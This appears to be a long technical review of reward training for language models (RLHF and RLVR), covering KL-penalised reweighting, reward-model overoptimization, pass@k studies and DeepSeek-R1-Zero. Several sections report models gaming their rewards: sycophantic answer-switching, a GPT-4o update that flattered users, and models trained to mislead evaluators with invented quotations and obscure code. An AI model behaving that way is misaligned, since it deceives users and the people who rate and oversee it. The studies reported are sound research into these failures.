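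The example depends heavily on the raters being completely fooled. If they scored persuasive errors 1 instead of 2, correct answers would reach 29% at β = 1 and approach 100% as β shrank. So even a slight preference for correct answers can greatly increase a model's share of them, provided the preference is consistent and the reward model captures it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely, also treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to condition a model. It emphasises that one can condition a model only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. A rater's approval is also an observation.

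They doubt, however, that this picture always describes what RLHF produces. The result might be a predictor conditioned on high reward or an agent trying to get high reward, and they think it is very hard to tell which. The formula doesn't distinguish the two, because it only gives the frequency of each output. Both kinds of model could produce the same outputs on the training prompts and then behave differently on other prompts.

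### Whether a filter can create anything

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The model would also never sample that output, so it could never receive a reward. But language models hardly ever give an output a probability of exactly zero, so this does not show that reward training cannot create anything.

The reason is the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists and is short enough for the model to write, even a very weak model gives it a probability above zero. (Real zeros do occur when developers tell the sampler to ignore unlikely tokens, or when the computer rounds a tiny number down.)

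The limit that matters in practice is how rarely the model samples a success. Take a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059$$

or about one in 170,000. The formula still allows a large improvement on this problem. With a reward of 1 for success and β of about 0.09, the optimal policy would succeed 35% of the time. But training has to find successes before it can reinforce them. If the model makes sixteen attempts each time it meets the problem, it will see a success about once in every 10,600 meetings.

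Now suppose that, as in the earlier example with two tricks, the model first practises on shorter problems made of the same steps. It solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, so sixteen attempts include at least one success 78% of the time, and training has plenty to work with. If this practice lifts each step to 0.9, the ten-step problem succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The model now solves it in about one attempt out of three, without ever having been rewarded for a ten-step solution.

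This assumes that the skill transfers, meaning that a step the model gets right 90% of the time in a short problem is just as reliable in a long one. If reliability fell to 60% in the long problem, the model would succeed once in 165 attempts. If the skill didn't transfer at all, the rate would stay at one in 170,000.

The formula treats each prompt separately and does not account for transfer between prompts. A prompt on which the model receives no reward keeps its original distribution, as it would in a model that stored a separate list of probabilities for every prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on short problems also changes what it does on long ones, and the filter view no longer holds exactly.

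### How many attempts a search needs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much a good base model matters when the learner has to find good answers by sampling. They measure this with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any output:

$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

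C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. If the ten-step problem has only one correct solution and the target policy always gives it, C is about 170,000.

They prove that in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw roughly C samples, unless it asks for the reward of a sizeable share of all possible answers, which is infeasible when the answers are long. The number is smaller if the KL penalty is strong, because the optimal policy can't raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. In the proof, there is one good answer, which the base model rarely gives. The algorithm can guess at parameter settings until one of them makes the answer likely, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or it can sample from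 the base model until the answer appears. The proof uses a single prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems from which to learn the steps.

A poor base model doesn't necessarily require more ratings or checks. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many answers but gets a reward for an answer only if it differs enough from those already scored. Coverage affects how much computation the algorithm needs, but not how many rewards.

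Coverage can also be much better when measured per token than over a whole output. Foster and colleagues show that the coefficient can be as low as 2 for each token but at least 2^H for an output of H tokens. In the ten-step problem, it is about 3.3 for each step. They describe a second algorithm whose computation grows with the per-token coefficient instead, because it can return to a partly written answer and explore what comes next. A "token" here could also be something longer, such as a lemma in a proof. The algorithm requires that the optimum can be represented by a policy that picks one token at a time and has the simple mathematical form they assume. They regard the result as a proof of concept.

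That simple form is the main difference between this theory and practice. It corresponds to training only the last layer of a network, which can reweight the features the network already computes but can't add new ones. Foster and colleagues think their lower bounds are relevant to other models too, but their algorithms are specific to this case.

### When a reward for the answer teaches the steps

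A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no direct information about which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when training can find the right steps anyway. Their simplified model already has a fixed set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. It trains only on successful attempts, without a KL penalty. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

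$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{the model uses this skill here})}{P(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{the model uses another skill here})}$$

On average, training makes the model more likely to use the skill if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Suppose each wrong step halves the chance that the final answer passes. The right skill then has a ratio of 2 at every step, however long the chain. Barzilai and colleagues prove that in such cases the number of training updates needed grows only with about the square of the chain's length, so doubling the steps takes roughly four times as many updates.

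This count of updates leaves out failed attempts, although in their set-up the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds. If the model starts by choosing the right skill 30% of the time, it solves a ten-step problem about once in 74 attempts, but a twenty-step problem only once in about 5,500. The model learns efficiently from its successes which steps to prefer, but it still has to find those successes, so the result is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues.

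In some problems, getting part of the work right doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer. In a parity problem, the model reads a row of bits and must determine whether a secret subset contains an even or odd number of ones. It either counts or ignores each bit. Even one wrong choice makes the final answer no better than a coin toss, so a right choice helps only if all the others are right too. For 20 bits, a right choice gives a model that begins by choosing at random an advantage of about one part in 524,000, and the training time grows exponentially with the number of bits. Barzilai and colleagues think real reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a mostly correct solution usually has a better chance of reaching the right answer than a completely wrong one.

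The same paper also gives a small problem where training improves the score but teaches the wrong method. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" for either prompt and "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is above 1/3.

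With large batches, a model that starts above 1/3 learns to write "1, 1" every time and is always right. One that starts at 0.3 learns to write "2, 2" every time, and its success rate rises from 34% to 50% and stays there. The filter formula would have avoided this by raising the probability of "1, 1", the only accepted answer, for prompt 2. The toy model cannot adjust the prompts separately because it uses the same probabilities for both. The shared parameters that made the ten-step problem solvable therefore help to keep this model's success rate at 50%.

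Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how step probabilities multiply in real models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. A chain of five steps succeeds in 0.24% of attempts if each step has a 0.3 chance of success, but in 17% if each has a 0.7 chance. The researchers call this problem a "multiplicative barrier". They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four symbolic systems, including a number line written in cipher and the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The test problems chained two to five operations that the models had never been trained to combine.

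Among the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and this group averaged about 60%. The product of the accuracies on the separate steps also predicted accuracy on whole problems fairly well (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96). So the skill transferred, at least for chains this short.

The 128 failures are weaker evidence that the model could not solve a problem before training. Wang and colleagues note that the failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Over three quarters of these problems also stayed below the 12.5% threshold after training. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had been good at, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training for the best average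 reward even when particular skills suffer.

They count the result as a new capability because they judge capability by success on the whole problem, not on the separate steps. Experiments that control everything a model was taught can test more directly whether it has learned to combine skills or only to use each one more reliably.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Many developers now use a weak KL penalty or none. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long chains of thought drops it as too conservative, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their training objective. Without the penalty, a verifier's reward has no single best policy, because a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct solutions. The formula no longer determines the final policy, but the starting model still matters because it controls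 which answers get sampled early in training.

As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the formula approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. In the mathematics example, clear and clumsy correct answers would each end up at 50%. But a real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly, and when β is very small, almost any gain in correctness outweighs staying close to the starting model. Memorising one correct solution is much easier for a network than keeping all of them in their original proportions.

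Dymetman demonstrates the effect with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine strings whose first and last symbols match, but each symbol the policy generates can depend only on the one before it. When 1/β was 5, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would have given nearly half its probability to the other six accepted strings. When 1/β was 10, training put 97% on 000 alone. The policy was artificially limited, but with a weak enough penalty, training also collapsed in a version where the policy could represent the filtered model.

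He offers this to explain why some RLVR-trained models have a higher pass@k than their base models when k is 1 but a lower one when k is large. He calls it a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. If he is right, reward training can leave a model with fewer kinds of solution than a perfect filter would keep.

Repeated training can move a model further than the limit on a single round. If developers take the trained model as the new reference and train again with the same reward and β, the reweighting compounds. In the example with the verifier, correct answers would go from 10% to 45% after one round, 86% after two, and 98% after three.

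Real runs also stop before they reach the optimum. When raters can't spot persuasive errors, stopping early helps somewhat, because the optimum is a bad result. A policy that had moved only as far as the formula allows at β = 2 would give persuasive errors 60% of the time instead of 78%, with almost the same share of correct answers. With a verifier, stopping early mainly makes the model miss its rarest successes. A run that includes the ten-step problem a thousand times, with sixteen attempts each time, has about a 9% chance of producing even one correct solution.

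## Experiments on training with human ratings

Training on human ratings can fail because the reward model predicts the raters' choices badly or because the raters approve wrong answers. More ratings help with the first problem but not the second, because the reward model only learns to predict the raters' mistakes more accurately.

### Pushing too hard against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model. Using human raters would have meant paying for new ratings at every stage, so they replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million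 to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

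$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 point above the starting model with the best of about 150 responses, and falls to 0.66 above it with the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

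If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the reward model keeps favouring length past the point where it helps. Karpathy's "The the the" is an extreme case of the same failure.

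Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training but peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score any more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

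*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold standard. Developers can collect new comparisons partway through training and retrain the reward model on them. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduced overoptimization from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated overoptimization.

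Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is too large, training starts to exploit the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes extra comparisons a slow way to improve. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%.

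Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this pattern well. The square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, but log M explained almost as much, so the sharply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

All of this work measures how far a language model can exploit a reward model. The gold standard is a program, so the original raters' mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

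### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of people approving of wrong answers. Two teams led from Anthropic did the early work and seemed to disagree about its cause. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues put a user's opinion in the prompt and checked whether the model's answer matched it. Large models already tended to match the user's opinion after next-token prediction, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied finished assistants, which would abandon correct answers when a user questioned them and praise a poem more if the user claimed to have written it. They traced this to the preference data, in which responses that agreed with the user were sometimes preferred over truthful ones.

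In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that both teams were right, but about different behaviours. They tested 13 openly released models from five families, including the base models and, for some families, the model from each later stage of training. The questions were multiple choice, which let them measure the probability each model gave to every option.

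Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead, because the count depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a model gives 77 a probability of 90% and 78 a probability of 5%, so the natural log of their ratio is 2.9. If a user's remark that the answer is 78 lowers this log-ratio by 3, the model switches. After further training, the same model may give 77 a probability of 99% and 78 only 0.5%, a log-ratio of 5.3. The same shift would then leave the answer at 77. Yao and colleagues found that further training did make models much more confident in their answers, with only small changes in accuracy on most of the tests. Many of the trained models therefore switched less often than their base models, even though the user's claim shifted the log-ratio at least as much.

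Models learned to defer to claims in the prompt through next-token prediction. Every base model moved further towards an option supposedly endorsed by a professor than towards one endorsed by a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". We would expect this from models trained to predict human text, in which professors are more often right. Yao and colleagues also compared how strongly different sources and wordings influenced base models and the finished models trained from them. The order matched in 196 of 200 comparisons.

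Models began giving way in conversation later in training. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. The finished models dropped over half of the answers they had been unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most sure of. When the reply instead named a wrong option, the finished models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. Some did so almost regardless of how sure they had been.

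But raters' approval can't fully explain why models back down either. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that had only been through instruction tuning backed down most, and training on preferences then made it firmer. In another open family, OLMo 2, each stage made the problem worse. The example conversations used for instruction tuning may already contain assistants that back down. Tülu 3 could also have picked up the habit from the language models that wrote most of its examples, if those models had learned it from ratings. Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of the training is responsible, and they mainly tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer with a single letter and don't reason first.

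Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly. The four were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

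Two hundred paid participants then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, and their trust in it at 3.73, compared with 4.26. The agreeable versions scored no higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model was already very agreeable. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they were writing. The quality of the final emails, as graded by another model, didn't differ detectably between assistants.

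The participants rated conversations about policy, which had no answer key, and the accuracy figures came from a different test, so the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed its disagreement. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would have rewarded the versions that gave in more easily.

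### Paid raters and thumbs-up buttons

The participants in that study were paid, but they rated conversations about their own opinions, as ordinary users do. A paid annotator usually judges replies to somebody else's prompt, follows written guidelines, and may have to justify the choice. A user is often judging a reply about their own plan, argument or poem, and may press the thumbs-up button just because the reply was pleasant. Agreeing with the rater probably raises ratings more among users than among paid annotators, although none of these studies compares the two groups directly.

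The best-known failure involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to users on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

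Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

This episode shows that user approval can mislead a developer both in training a model and in judging whether it is ready, since OpenAI used similar signals for both. It is weaker evidence about which change caused the problem, because OpenAI described the click-based reward as a likely contributor and did not publish runs with and without it. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the older reward signal had been limiting the sycophancy, so the episode is weak evidence that every kind of feedback makes models sycophantic.

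### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Sycophancy is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. It would be worse if training on approval taught a model to make errors that raters can't detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens, using about 150 hours of work by human evaluators.

For the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Wen and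 colleagues compared the judgements with reliable answers, which came from readers without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

The researchers trained the reading model, based on Llama 2 7B, in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models. The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched human verdicts nearly as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

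Approval went up in all three runs, and correctness barely changed:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

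In the first reading run, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task, so they had not become lazier. Most individual evaluators got worse, so a few easily misled people don't explain the result.

The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing, while the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only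 27% of the full set. The earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, which meant giving the right answer on the reading task and passing all the tests on the programming task. They then had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because nothing had rewarded the model for explaining itself well. Wen and colleagues concluded that flaws in the original rewards had led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

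### The re-examination of the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this study. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, reward again rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

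The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before showing it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough to answer the questions. A model that answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time at best, unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer.

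The reward model had even less information, because it never saw the story. It received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it had to score the argument on how it sounded. The original paper's first author told them that this followed earlier research, in which human judges hadn't seen the full story either. But those judges had other aids for checking an argument that the reward model lacked. The paper didn't mention the choice to withhold the story from the reward model.

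The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, but training still made the arguments more persuasive. This resembles the worked example of persuasive errors, in which raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training against a reward model built on general human preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

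They also ran the new set-up with the story cut short again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. In one passage, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this result doesn't support that. The newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference too, but they didn't have the computing power to test the two separately.

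Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model, and ran no new study with people. Nobody knows whether the repaired model would mislead evaluators less, or whether its remaining errors are harder to catch. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not rerun that training.

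The original evaluators did see the stories, and they accepted more wrong answers after training. This finding holds for a model whose reward couldn't depend on the facts, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers normally try to give the reward model the text it is judging. The faults also weaken the comparison with the run rewarded for correctness. That run's reward came from the answer key, so it was based on different information from the original reward, as well as being free of human bias. Chandna and colleagues still think the general danger is real, and say that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

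### Raters who contradict themselves

In these experiments, the raters at least had a correct answer to find. Developers also ask people to rate how harmful, polite or helpful a response is, and those raters may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compare this with a problem that survey researchers have known about since the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that many had answered effectively at random.

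Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 36%. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

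Some of the PluriHarms pairs weren't equivalent, so a large difference in ratings could be reasonable. For three pairs that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 17% of ratings still differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This suggests that they were not simply adding random noise, which one would expect to cause errors in both directions.

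There is no answer key for harm, so the results don't establish that the consistent raters were right or that nearly a fifth of the labels were wrong. Part of the pattern could also come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything above 90 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, however little thought they give it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also expect people to be more reliable when one response is clearly better than the other, as with two answers to a sum.

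Even so, their result is relevant to the hope that enough ratings will average out the errors. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, reward models kept improving with more data although a third of the labels were wrong, because those errors were random. If raters share a bias towards leniency or agreeable answers, their errors don't cancel out, and the reward model would learn the bias better with more data.

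### Why verifiers need separate evidence

The repaired reading experiment counts against the strongest form of the filter view. Its reward model had learned what people like in general, and nobody rewarded the right answer directly, yet accuracy rose by 23 points once the reward model was given the story. People's approval evidently carries a good deal of information about what is correct, but much less when they are short of time, when the reply concerns their own opinions, or when the reward model isn't given what they saw.

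Most of these failures have no direct counterpart in RLVR, because persuasive writing doesn't affect a verifier's score. But replacing human raters with a program doesn't by itself ensure that a model learns to solve problems. Wen and colleagues' programming reward already came from a program, but it ran only two easy tests, so their model learned to pass easy tests.

These experiments also don't show whether reward training gives a model new abilities. The gain from 49% to 72% came on questions with two options, where even a model that guesses will hit the right answer within a few attempts. The gain could come from sharpening or from a new skill at reading. Distinguishing the two requires comparing pass@k before and after training on problems that guessing can't solve.

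## Comparing models before and after training on checked answers

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length from automatic checks, with no raters and no instruction tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that researchers at DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual training on worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each in its own tags. The model earned rewards for mathematics answers and programs that passed the checks, and a further reward for using the tags correctly. The researchers did not use reward models in this training because they had seen models exploit them in long runs.

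The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares 16 attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If three of the sixteen attempts at the prime question reach the correct answer, 77, each of them has an advantage of about 2.1, and each wrong attempt has about −0.5. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about 3.9, so rare successes count for more. DeepSeek trained the model on about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates. The KL penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 updates, so the model could move much further from the base model than a single round of the reweighting formula allows.

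During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both of these final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's responses also grew much longer, and accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in the run.

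The researchers describe several behaviours that they had not explicitly taught. The model began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version stopped partway, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started over. The finished model also mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought and was hard to read, as might be expected when nothing rewarded readability.

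These behaviours may not have been new to the model. According to an appendix to the same paper, the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix's explanation is that the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. This is close to the filter view, which is compatible with a rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%.

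### How pass@k separates reach from reliability

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

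| Attempts per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is about eight times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both get 18 or more attempts. Researchers can conclude from such a reversal that training made some solutions more reliable and others harder to find. If the trained model instead solves more problems at every number of attempts they can test, training has probably enabled it to solve new ones.

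Researchers estimate pass@k for a problem by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One correct response in 1,024 gives an estimated pass@256 of 25%. When k equals n, a single correct response gives an estimate of 100%.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in almost all their comparisons. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions of the same models trained with RLVR, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one that reads images, though most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned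 models.

Each model got the same prompt before and after training, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.6. At each step, they excluded the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. They drew between 128 and 1,024 responses to each problem.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many from physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 and 4 others.

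Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

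Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 updates, during which pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 updates, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of that drop seems to come from overfitting to a small set of problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same data, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, although none of the six algorithms clearly extended it.

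Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point and so might protect the rare solutions. Accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 dropped considerably. Making the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's restored only part of the lost ability to solve problems when given many attempts.

Their claim that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model has weaker support. They took 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two AIME problems and measured the probability the base model assigned to them. It was high, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses. Two problems are very few for such a general conclusion.

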